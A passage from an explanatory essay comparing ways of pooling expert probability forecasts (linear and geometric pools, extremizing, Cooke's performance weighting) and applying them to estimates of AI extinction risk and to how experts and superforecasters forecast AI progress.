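| Before the incident | 10% | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| Experts update, then we pool | 50% | 90% | 75% | 70% |
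| We pool, then update the pool | – | – | 75% | 79.4% |

With linear pooling, a safeguard whose action threshold is 75% would pass or fail depending on whether the analyst updated the forecasts before or after pooling them. The participants in FRI's tournament have not updated their forecasts since 2022, but an analyst could update their geometric pool directly and get the same result as if each participant had updated first. Genest's theorem requires that they would all agree on how strong the new evidence is. This condition may not hold, because people who disagree about AI risk often also disagree about what an incident shows.

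Mennen objects that external Bayesianity is undesirable because it ignores what the evidence reveals about the experts. Suppose the incident had a 90% chance of occurring if the disaster is coming and a 10% chance otherwise. Expert A should then have given the incident an 18% chance and expert B a 50% chance. If the two are rival models, B's better prediction should raise its weight from 50% to 73.5%. The linear pool of the updated forecasts is then 79.4%, the same as pooling before updating, so the inconsistency in the table disappears. But the geometric pool with the new weights is 83.4%, while pooling before updating gives 75%, so geometric pooling is now the inconsistent method.

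This objection is good if the experts disagree because they use different models, only one of which is right, but it fails if they use the same model and have seen different evidence. In the earlier example, where the experts found evidence of 9 to 1 for and 11 to 1 against, new evidence would multiply the combined odds. It wouldn't show that either expert had been a worse judge, so there would be no reason to change the weights. External Bayesianity is therefore worth having to the extent that experts disagree because they have different evidence.

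### Very low forecasts, and zero

Suppose an outsider puts the risk of some event at 10%, and an insider with privileged information puts it at 0.1%. Averaging their log-odds gives 1.04%. If the insider had stronger evidence and said 0.01%, the result would fall to 0.33%. Averaging their probabilities would hardly reflect this tenfold change in the insider's forecast, since the result would fall only from 5.05% to 5.005%.

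Mennen thinks this example is unfair because we are told who is informed, and anyone who knew that would give the insider more weight. With 90% of the weight on the insider, the linear pool is 1.09%, close to the geometric pool with equal weights. But the linear pool still can't fall below 1% with those weights, however much the insider knows, because the outsider's estimate of 10% has a tenth of the weight.

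Another argument doesn't require us to know who is informed. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, assume that every expert is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 0.1% chance happen about one time in a thousand. A calibrated expert needs strong evidence to answer 0.1%, whereas an answer of 50% gives no evidence either way. They conclude that pooling the two answers should give the event a fairly low probability. The geometric pool is about 3%, and the linear pool is about 25%.

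An answer of 50% may mean "no idea", and averaging log-odds reduces the influence of such answers when the other forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI system that forecasts each question five times and averages the log-odds. The paper reports that if the good runs give about 95%, one failed run lowers the pooled forecast by about 9 percentage points when probabilities are averaged, but by only about 4 when log-odds are averaged. These figures are consistent with a failed run that returns 50%. Similarly, four forecasts of 5% and one of 50% give 14% when probabilities are averaged and 8.7% when log-odds are averaged.

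The drawback of this sensitivity is that a single answer of 0% forces the pooled forecast to 0%, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. For example, nine experts at 50% and one at 0% pool to 0%. Likewise, a single answer of 100% forces the pooled forecast to 100%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the average is undefined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of combining AI forecasters, uses 50% in that case, purely as a convention.

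Defenders of averaging log-odds can reply that nobody should say 0% about an event that could happen. Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying its odds, so a person who really meant 0% would stay at 0% whatever they saw. In a survey, 0% more often means "less than half a per cent" or "too small to think about". The usual remedy is to replace it with a small positive number, but the pooled estimate then depends on which number is used.

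| Replacement for the 0% | Geometric pool |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 5.2% |
| One in a million | 3.4% |
| One in a billion | 1.7% |

The answer can change almost fourfold depending on what the analyst guesses one person meant. How much this matters for AI surveys depends on how many respondents enter zeros.

Answers just above zero cause a similar problem. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example in which one expert assigns a tiny probability to an event that then happens, and the pool's score can never recover. They rule out such cases by assuming that experts are calibrated, since a calibrated expert would almost never be that wrong. Nobody has been able to test this assumption for forecasts of AI extinction. Superforecasters have good records on short-range questions, but no one has a record of 0.1% forecasts for events due by 2100. Geometric pooling of such forecasts therefore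 relies on short-range skill that may or may not carry over to long-range questions.

### The log-score guarantee

Geometric pooling has the same guarantee under the logarithmic score that linear pooling has under the Brier score: the largest certain improvement over copying a random expert. Here are the two experts at 10% and 50% again, with the logarithmic score (in natural logarithms) turned into a penalty by reversing its sign:

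| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Smaller of the two improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert | 1.498 | 0.399 | 0 |
| 25% (geometric pool) | 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.112 |
| 30% (linear pool) | 1.204 | 0.357 | 0.043 |

The geometric pool improves on the random expert by 0.112 whether or not the event happens. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that the best pool for a given scoring rule has the same advantage under every outcome. The geometric pool is also, in one sense, the fairest compromise between the experts. Neyman and Roughgarden show that if it were the true probability, the experts' forecasts would on average be less wrong, by the logarithmic score, than if any other probability were true.

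As the table shows, the linear pool also beats the random expert under the logarithmic score, though by less than the geometric pool does. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that averaging probabilities can't do worse than the average individual forecast under either score. Geometric pooling has no such guarantee under the Brier score, where its 25% did worse than the random expert if the event happened.

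So the argument depends on whether the logarithmic score is the right one for rare disasters. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and the forecast is 1%. On average, the Brier score penalizes this error as much as a forecast of 50.9% when the true probability is 50%, since both are off by 0.9 percentage points. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about 40 times as much as the second. A cost-benefit analysis treats the two errors equally, as the Brier score does, because 0.9 percentage points of a $100 billion loss is $0.9 billion in both cases.

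The logarithmic score makes more sense if the pooled figure is a starting point for further reasoning. Suppose an analyst pools estimates of 10% and 0.1%, then receives evidence of 20 to 1 in favour of the event. A linear pool of 5.05% rises to 51.5%, and a geometric pool of 1.04% rises to 17.4%. Because proportional differences between small probabilities can become large absolute differences after updating, a regulator who expects to revise the estimate every year has more reason to get those proportions right than one who will use the estimate once.

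### When splitting an outcome helps

Geometric pooling's failure of marginalization might sometimes be a strength, as Neyman's example of the monster under one of three beds shows. If we ask only whether the monster is under the third bed, both experts say 49.98%, and both pools give the same figure. If we ask about all three beds, the geometric pool gives the third bed 94.6%, because the experts' answers now show that they have ruled out different beds. A method that satisfies marginalization can't use that information.

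This reply is convincing only when the split reflects something the experts know. Dividing catastrophe into extinction and lesser disasters may help if one expert has studied what could kill everyone and another has studied what could kill a tenth of humanity. If they have only divided a vague worry among more categories, the pooled probability still shifts in the predictable direction that Mennen complained about. An organisation that uses geometric pooling for several overlapping risks should fix the list of outcomes before it sees any forecasts, and pool over the most detailed list for which the experts have evidence.

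### Tests on resolved questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared pooling methods in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. Their own method, an extremized geometric pool, did best. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher who argued for geometric pooling in the 2021 debate, reports that the plain geometric pool also beat the linear pool and the median on the same data.

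Simon M, another participant in that debate, ran a larger test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. With every forecast weighted equally, the average penalties were as follows:

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Geometric mean of raw probabilities | 0.128 | 0.409 |

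The geometric pool beat the linear pool on both scores, including the Brier score, for which linear pooling has the better guarantee. The margin was modest. A difference of 0.029 in the logarithmic penalty means the geometric pool typically gave about 3% more probability to what happened (say, 72% rather than 70%). Weighting recent forecasts more heavily made a bigger difference than the choice of pool.

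The raw geometric mean in the last row, an inconsistent shortcut, did as well as the geometric pool or slightly better. Simon M's explanation is that Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, and the raw geometric mean always lowers the answer. When Sevilla applied it to the chances of the events *not* happening, its score became much worse. Any method in the table could score well by cancelling a bias of this particular crowd. Geometric pooling usually gives lower answers than linear pooling when most forecasts are low, so it may have gained a little from the same bias.

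Other comparisons have been closer. In 1978 David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two methods performed about equally well. Peng and colleagues tested 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about real events. By the Brier score, the linear pool did at least as well as both members of the pair in 66% of cases and the geometric pool in 61%. But the geometric pool came within 5% of the best single forecaster in its group slightly more often, in 33% of cases against 31%.

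Mennen has another explanation for the human results. The crowds in these tests were underconfident, so anything that made their forecasts more extreme would have improved the scores, and geometric pools tend to be further from 50% than linear pools. The Metaculus community was underconfident, by about 22% before 2020 and about 4% afterwards on the site's own measure. But if this were the whole explanation, the geometric pool's advantage should have shrunk as calibration improved. Instead, in a later version of the test that gave recent forecasts more weight, its lead in the logarithmic penalty was 0.013 over 856 questions and 0.020 over the latest 330, when the community was better calibrated.

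One can also correct the underconfidence directly and see whether averaging log-odds still helps. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) compared models that averaged either probabilities or log-odds and corrected the calibration either before or after averaging. The best of the simpler models corrected each person's forecasts first and then averaged the log-odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than that of plain averaging, though much of this gain may have come from the correction itself. Sevilla also found that, when each method was extremized by its own best factor, the geometric pool still did better on the logarithmic score but tied on the Brier score. Underconfidence therefore probably explains only part of the advantage of averaging log-odds.

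A more serious limitation is that the test questions had much less extreme answers than questions about AI risk. Satopää and colleagues used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in a US government forecasting tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%, mostly about events less than a year away. Simon M's data recorded forecasts only from 1% to 99%, so a Metaculus user who believed 0.1% was recorded as forecasting 1%. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38%, is below that range.

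The methods also differ least for moderate probabilities, where the evidence about which is more accurate is best. In Sevilla's simulations, forecasts between about 10% and 90% typically produced pools within 3 percentage points of each other, while forecasts ranging from 0.7% to 99.2% produced gaps of up to 18 points. Combining the 20% and 0.12% forecasts of FRI's concerned and sceptical groups gives a linear pool of 10.06% and a geometric pool of 1.7%. No test on resolved questions has shown which of those figures is closer to the truth.

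## The case for extremizing the pooled forecast

Linear pools, geometric pools and medians all fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, but sometimes the right forecast lies outside that range. Neyman gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. Two experts forecast tomorrow's flip. Each has seen one practice flip land heads, so each gives heads a 67% chance (2/3). That is also the right pooled forecast if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the evidence is two heads out of two and the right forecast is 75%. All three methods give 67% in both cases.

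Extremizing tries to correct this by moving the pooled forecast further from a baseline. If the factor is a, then

log-odds of the result = log-odds of the baseline + a × (log-odds of the pool − log-odds of the baseline)

A baseline of 50% has log-odds of zero, so extremizing just multiplies the pooled log-odds by a. In the coin example, the pool's odds are 2 and the right odds are 3, so the right factor is ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58. If the experts saw the same flip, the right factor is 1, which leaves the pooled forecast unchanged.

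### Why the average is too cautious

The two experts who saw different flips are each perfectly calibrated, but their average isn't. When the average is 67%, heads comes up 75% of the time, and when it is 33%, 25% of the time. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, credit Hora (2004) and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with showing that linear pools are underconfident in this way. Changing the experts' weights doesn't help. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that if forecasters accurately use different information, a pool that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts will in practice lose or distort some of that information.

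*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two causes for averaged forecasts being too moderate. One is random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the evidence supports 5%, but half the forecasters overstate the odds fourfold and the other half understate them fourfold. Their answers are 17.4% and 1.3%, which average 9.3%. The errors cancel in log-odds but not in probabilities, because there is much more room above 5% than below it. The median avoids this distortion, and arguably the geometric pool does too, because it averages log-odds. Random error is therefore not a reason to extremize a geometric pool.

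The other cause affects all three methods. Forecasters who know they have seen only part of the evidence sensibly stay close to their starting estimates. The pooled forecast is then just as cautious, even though the group has seen much more evidence than any one member. If ten people each move from 50% to 60% on separate evidence that favors the event by 1.5 to 1, their combined evidence favors it by about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰), which justifies a forecast of 98%.

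### Multiplying the odds and counting the prior once

If each expert's evidence is independent of the others' once we know whether the event happens, the exact answer for n experts is

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ) / (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹

The prior is the probability everyone held before finding their own evidence. Each forecast already includes it, so multiplying n forecasts counts it n times. Lichtendahl and colleagues explain that the correction removes the extra copies. Suppose two experts start at 1% and separate evidence moves each to 5%. Their odds are 1/19 each and the prior odds are 1/99, so the pooled odds are (1/19)² × 99 = 0.274, which is a probability of 21.5%. Without the correction, the pooled probability is 0.28%, which is lower than the prior even though both experts found evidence for the event.

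The formula is equivalent to extremizing the geometric pool away from the prior by a factor of n, the number of experts. With more than a few experts, the results become hard to believe. If ten experts each forecast 5%, the pooled forecast is 99.999% with a prior of 1%, but about 1 in 6 trillion with a prior of 50%.

Independence also requires more than having no observations in common. The experts who saw different flips of the coin meet that condition, but multiplying their odds gives 4 to 1, or 80%, when the right answer is 75%. The result is too high because both flips are partly evidence about the same thing, the coin's bias. With ten experts who each saw a different flip land heads, the formula gives 99.9% and the right answer is 91.7%.

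The right factor also depends on how far each expert has moved beyond the prior. Lichtendahl and colleagues give a formula for cases like the coin, where the factor multiplies the distance from the prior in probability rather than in log-odds. The factor is 1.5 when each of two experts has seen one flip, but only 1.01 when each has seen a hundred. Experts with that much data hardly rely on the prior, so there is little excess caution to remove.

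### A factor for unknown overlap

In practice, nobody knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for the pooling method that does best in the worst case. After we choose a method, an adversary chooses what each expert knows to make the method perform badly. The method's score is the percentage of the possible improvement in squared error that it achieves, where 0% is no better than using the prior and 100% is as good as knowing all the experts' evidence.

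The adversary has to obey one condition, called projective substitutes. Roughly, a new piece of evidence must be worth less to people who already have more evidence. Without such a condition, no method can guarantee anything. Suppose two experts each see a random 0 or 1, and the event happens only if the digits differ. Both experts will always say 50%, although together they know the answer. Ord's card game, in which A and B each say 50% and C certainly has the king, also breaks the condition. Extremizing by a factor of 2 from the true prior of one-third would raise the pooled forecast to 67%, still far from 100%, and extremizing from 50% would leave it at 50%.

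Neyman and Roughgarden average the experts' estimates and multiply the distance from the known prior by

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

where k is the number of experts.

| Experts | Factor d | Guaranteed share, plain average | Guaranteed share, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.42 | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 25% | 31% |

The factor rises to 1.62 for ten experts and approaches √3, about 1.73, for very large panels. It is a compromise, because the right factor for ten experts is 10 if each holds a separate part of a sum and 1 if they all hold the same information. For two experts, Neyman and Roughgarden proved that no method can guarantee more than the 76% in the table.

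All of this assumes we know the prior. If we don't, no method can guarantee much more than plain averaging does. With five experts, averaging guarantees 34%, and no method can guarantee more than 36%. This companion result to the theorem for extremizing therefore supports averaging when the prior is unknown.

The theorem covers linear pools of probabilities, because a probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Sevilla, who had been doubtful about extremizing, applied the same factor to log-odds, which the theorem doesn't cover, and found that it worked well on Metaculus data. The two versions can differ a lot for small risks. With a 1% prior, a 5% pool and a factor of 1.73, extremizing the probability gives 7.9% and extremizing the log-odds gives 15%. Sevilla reports that Neyman had doubts about the extension and thought the factor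 should ultimately come from data.

### The baseline decides the direction

Baron et al. and Satopää et al. call a forecast more extreme if it is further from 50%. Lichtendahl et al. measure distance from the prior instead. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so they count a 40% forecast of rain there as more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though 40% is closer to 50%.

For a rare event, the choice of baseline determines whether extremizing lowers or raises the estimate. Suppose the pooled chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% (log-odds of −2.944) and the extremizing factor is 1.5. With a 50% baseline, whose log-odds are 0, extremizing gives 1.5 × −2.944 = −4.417, or 1.2%. With a 1% baseline (log-odds of −4.595), the pooled forecast is 1.651 above the baseline, so extremizing gives −4.595 + 1.5 × 1.651 = −2.119, or 10.7%.

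| Baseline | Pooled 5%, factor 1.5 | Pooled 5%, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 21.5% |
| 0.1% | 27.6% | 73.5% |

If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 gives an expected cost of $1.2 billion with the 50% baseline and $10.7 billion with the 1% prior. A $3 billion safeguard that is certain to work would therefore fail a cost-benefit test with the 50% baseline but pass easily with the 1% prior. A larger factor widens the gap, so an analyst who is unsure of the baseline has a reason to keep the factor small.

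A lower baseline gives a higher answer because extremizing assumes that each forecaster has some evidence the others lack. Forecasters who began at 0.1% and ended at 5% must have found strong evidence of danger, so combining their evidence raises the estimate. A 50% baseline implies that everyone began by thinking a catastrophe as likely as not and then found separate reasons for reassurance, so combining those reasons lowers the estimate. Few people who work on AI risk would say they reached 5% that way. The 50% baseline is common because it makes the formula simple, but for AI risk it always gives the lower estimate.

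Choosing a better baseline is hard. The prior for rain in Phoenix comes from weather records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. One could count the roughly 3,000 centuries that humans have survived and put the chance of extinction in the next century at about 1 in 3,000. Extremizing from that baseline by a factor of 1.5 raises a pooled 5% to 40%. Someone else could object that nearly all of those centuries passed without advanced technology, let alone AI, and look instead at what has happened to species that met a more capable competitor. That would give a much higher prior and might reverse the direction of the adjustment. Forecasters have these same arguments about AI risk, so an analyst who picks a baseline is taking a side in the disagreement that pooling was supposed to settle.

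A commenter on Sevilla's work suggested two ways to find a baseline without picking a reference class. One is to use an earlier pooled forecast on the same question. This would help to interpret new evidence, but the earlier forecast would need its own baseline. The other is to ask well-calibrated generalists who have done little research, and extremize the specialists' forecasts away from theirs. Superforecasters could fill this role, but those in FRI's tournament had spent four months on the subject, so their answers are a poor proxy for the experts' starting point. The experts may also have had no common starting point. If a worried expert began at 20% and a sceptical one at 0.1%, there is no single prior to put into the formula.

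### Tests of extremizing factors

The best-known evidence for extremizing comes from the geopolitical forecasts that Satopää and colleagues studied. Neyman reports that a factor of 2 works well on that data. *Aggregating forecasts* explains that Satopää and colleagues fitted the factor to the data and treated it as a measure of systematic bias in the individual forecasts. Their extremized geometric pool did best even though its statistical assumptions were false for the real forecasts.

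Results from Metaculus are more mixed. Simon M pooled forecasts on 847 questions geometrically, giving recent forecasts more weight, and extremized the results away from 50% by a factor of 2.5. Extremizing improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the logarithmic penalty from 0.370 to 0.386. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes severely. A factor of 2.5 turns a 10% forecast into 0.4%, which reduces the penalty by 0.10 if the event doesn't happen and increases it by 3.2 if it does. This improves the average logarithmic score only if events forecast at 10% happen less than about 3% of the time.

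Sevilla then tried 1.5, which did better than no extremizing, and later ran a larger comparison on 899 questions, again giving recent forecasts more weight:

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool, not extremized | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Factor 1.55, baseline 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, baseline 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, baseline 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

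Sevilla chose 1.55 because it roughly minimized the logarithmic penalty on these same questions. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor did almost as well without being fitted to them, which is better evidence. The 36% baseline is the share of the questions that resolved "yes". Nobody could have known that share exactly beforehand, though Sevilla found some evidence that it is fairly stable over time. Moving the baseline from 50% to 36% improved the logarithmic penalty by more than half as much as extremizing had. People might defend baselines for AI catastrophe that are much further apart than that, and there are no resolved questions to choose between them.

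Simon M doubted that the gains would last, because some factor will always improve the past forecasts of a crowd that isn't perfectly calibrated, and because the Metaculus community's underconfidence had mostly disappeared after 2020. Sevilla replied that a community's confidence probably changes slowly, and that a factor of 1.5 had also helped on the latest 330 questions. Sevilla gave about a 70% chance that a factor tuned on the last 100 questions would beat no extremizing on the next 100. Simon M tested this rule on past data, always tuning the factor on the previous 100 questions. Over roughly the last 200 questions, extremizing did only marginally better than the plain geometric pool. AI Impacts' review of the Good Judgment Project reports that one expert thought extremizing had succeeded there by luck.

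On this evidence, a modest extremizing factor probably helps a little when a crowd has recently been underconfident on similar questions. The evidence doesn't show whether AI forecasters are underconfident on questions that resolve by 2100. Their 5% could as easily be too low as too high.

### Forecasters who read the same arguments

Extremizing is worth doing only if forecasters know different things. Suppose a share s of each expert's evidence is common to all of them, the rest is separate, and everyone's total evidence is equally strong. For k experts, the right extremizing factor is s + k(1 − s). With ten experts, the factor is 10 if they share no evidence, 1.9 if they share 90% of it, and 1 if they share all of it. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when experts share information, it can even be right to move the pool *towards* the prior. They add that this is common, since experts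 often have similar training and use similar models.

Simon M made a related objection about Metaculus, where forecasters can see the community's forecast before giving their own. The participants in FRI's tournament had even more in common, since they read the same background material and argued in teams for months. If the same argument persuaded a hundred of them to give 5%, extremizing would count that one argument many times. If the argument is wrong, extremizing would also magnify the mistake.

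Neyman suspects that a wide spread of forecasts is a sign that forecasters have separate information, and so a reason to extremize more. Forecasts of AI risk do vary widely, but people can also reach very different figures from the same evidence because they started with different priors or find different arguments convincing. Finding out how much evidence AI forecasters share therefore requires data beyond the spread.

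Shared arguments also affect the baseline. If the analyst knows them too, they belong in the prior, which becomes the probability someone would give after reading the common literature but before learning anything that only one forecaster knows. If that probability is 5%, extremizing leaves a pooled 5% unchanged, whatever the factor. If nobody can estimate it, there is no sound way to choose between the extremized figures of 1.2% and 10.7%, and the unextremized pool is safer.

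## The case for weighting forecasters by track record

Equal weights are a sensible default when nobody knows which forecasters are better. But many forecasters have answered earlier questions that have since resolved, and track-record weighting uses their scores on those questions to set the weights in a linear or geometric pool. This method also helps a government justify its figure, because the weights come from a rule that everyone accepted in advance and no official has to decide whom to believe.

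### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of weighting forecasters by track record is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology set out in a 1991 book. Scientists used it throughout the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and the World Health Organization used it to study food-borne disease. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

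The analyst starts by asking experts seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. One study asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

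The calibration score measures how far the expert's results differ from those percentages. With M seed questions, and shares s₁ to s₄ of the true answers in the four intervals, the analyst calculates

T = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst approximates this probability using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means poor calibration.

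The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It compares the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over all plausible answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. Here are three experts with ten seed questions each, invented information scores and a cut-off of 0.05:

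| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 59% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 41% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.005 | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them. Even without the cut-off, C would get only 0.4% of the weight, because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. The analyst combines the experts' distributions in a weighted linear pool, scores that pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off whose pool scores best.

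The formula is more precise than the evidence behind it. Hanea and Nane compare two experts, A and B, whose answers differ only in four medians. They regard both as well calibrated and warn against taking differences in score like theirs too seriously. But the formula would give A about twice B's weight if their information scores were equal.

### Performance on new questions

Weights that fit the seed questions might fail on other questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested this on 49 studies with 530 experts in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020). They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the pools on the rest, and averaged the results over many splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score (calibration times information) was typically 1.63 times as high.

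Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted pools had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights; perfect calibration would average 0.5. Both scores are good, especially since about three-quarters of the individual experts failed a standard calibration test.

Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If the experts were equally skilled, the real panel's average calibration should be above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It was in 20, which is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at the kind of question in the study.

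Identifying the better experts in a particular panel is harder. A study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it varied between 0% and 100%. They accept that their tests support the method but not any specific set of weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a stronger criticism by Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten seed questions are too few to judge calibration and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts would take 1,546 judgments.

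One unexpected event can also affect the answers to several seed questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) re-examined a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 seed questions asked about terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. A global surge in violence would have pushed all eight answers in the same direction. By Calleo's main estimate, the 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, Cooke's score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected only 5%. The pooled forecasts in these simulations were no worse as a result, because most of the experts whose weight was reduced were poorly calibrated. But the problem is likely to affect AI forecasts, since one unexpected advance can raise scores on many benchmarks.

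Cooke's model can't simply be applied to the AI surveys. Nearly all its uses concern quantities, such as the number of contaminated samples, while extinction is a yes-or-no event. Hanea and Nane say the version for discrete outcomes has rarely been used and needs many more seed questions.

### Weighting on Metaculus

The choice of weights can affect accuracy more than the choice of pooling formula. In Simon M's test on 847 Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight reduced the geometric pool's logarithmic penalty from 0.409 to 0.370, a larger improvement than switching from linear to geometric pooling produced.

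Those weights depended on the age of a forecast, not on the forecaster's accuracy. Metaculus also produced its own forecast, which took users' past accuracy into account. That forecast had a penalty of 0.359, but it covered only 722 questions, so the comparison is rough. Its performance later declined relative to the simpler pools. The evidence therefore supports weighting by recency more strongly than weighting by skill. By that reasoning, the forecasts from FRI's tournament should get less weight because they date from 2022, regardless of who made them.

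### What the superforecasters' record implies

The strongest reason to trust superforecasters about AI is that they have repeatedly made accurate probabilistic forecasts from incomplete evidence. AI experts may understand the technology better, but building AI systems or publishing papers about them doesn't test their forecasting ability. A policymaker who can't judge the technical arguments can still check whose past forecasts were accurate. On this view, the pooled estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 should move from the AI experts' median (3%) towards the superforecasters' (0.38%).

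| Weight on superforecasters | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 25% | 2.35% | 1.80% |
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 75% | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| 100% | 0.38% | 0.38% |

These figures treat each group's median as a single forecast, so they ignore disagreement within each group. The choice of weight can change the estimate by a factor of about eight. If a safeguard is justified when the estimated risk is above 1%, it is justified under linear pooling until superforecasters get 76% of the weight, but under geometric pooling only until they get 53%.

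A good general forecasting record doesn't always go with a low estimate of AI risk. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader pointed out that some of the strongest performers in a public forecasting contest, including Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample and that social ties among forecasters might explain the higher estimates.

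### How the record has held up on AI

The tournament's short-range questions allow a more direct comparison. In 2025 FRI scored 38 that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
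| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave these outcomes an average of 24.6% and the superforecasters only 9.7%.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so pooling helped much more than picking the right group would have. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the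 current trend.

The experts' better results on AI may partly reflect optimism about technology in their own fields. The median climate expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the climate experts by more. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

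More recently, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists' forecasts were lower, and AI had reached 94% by September.

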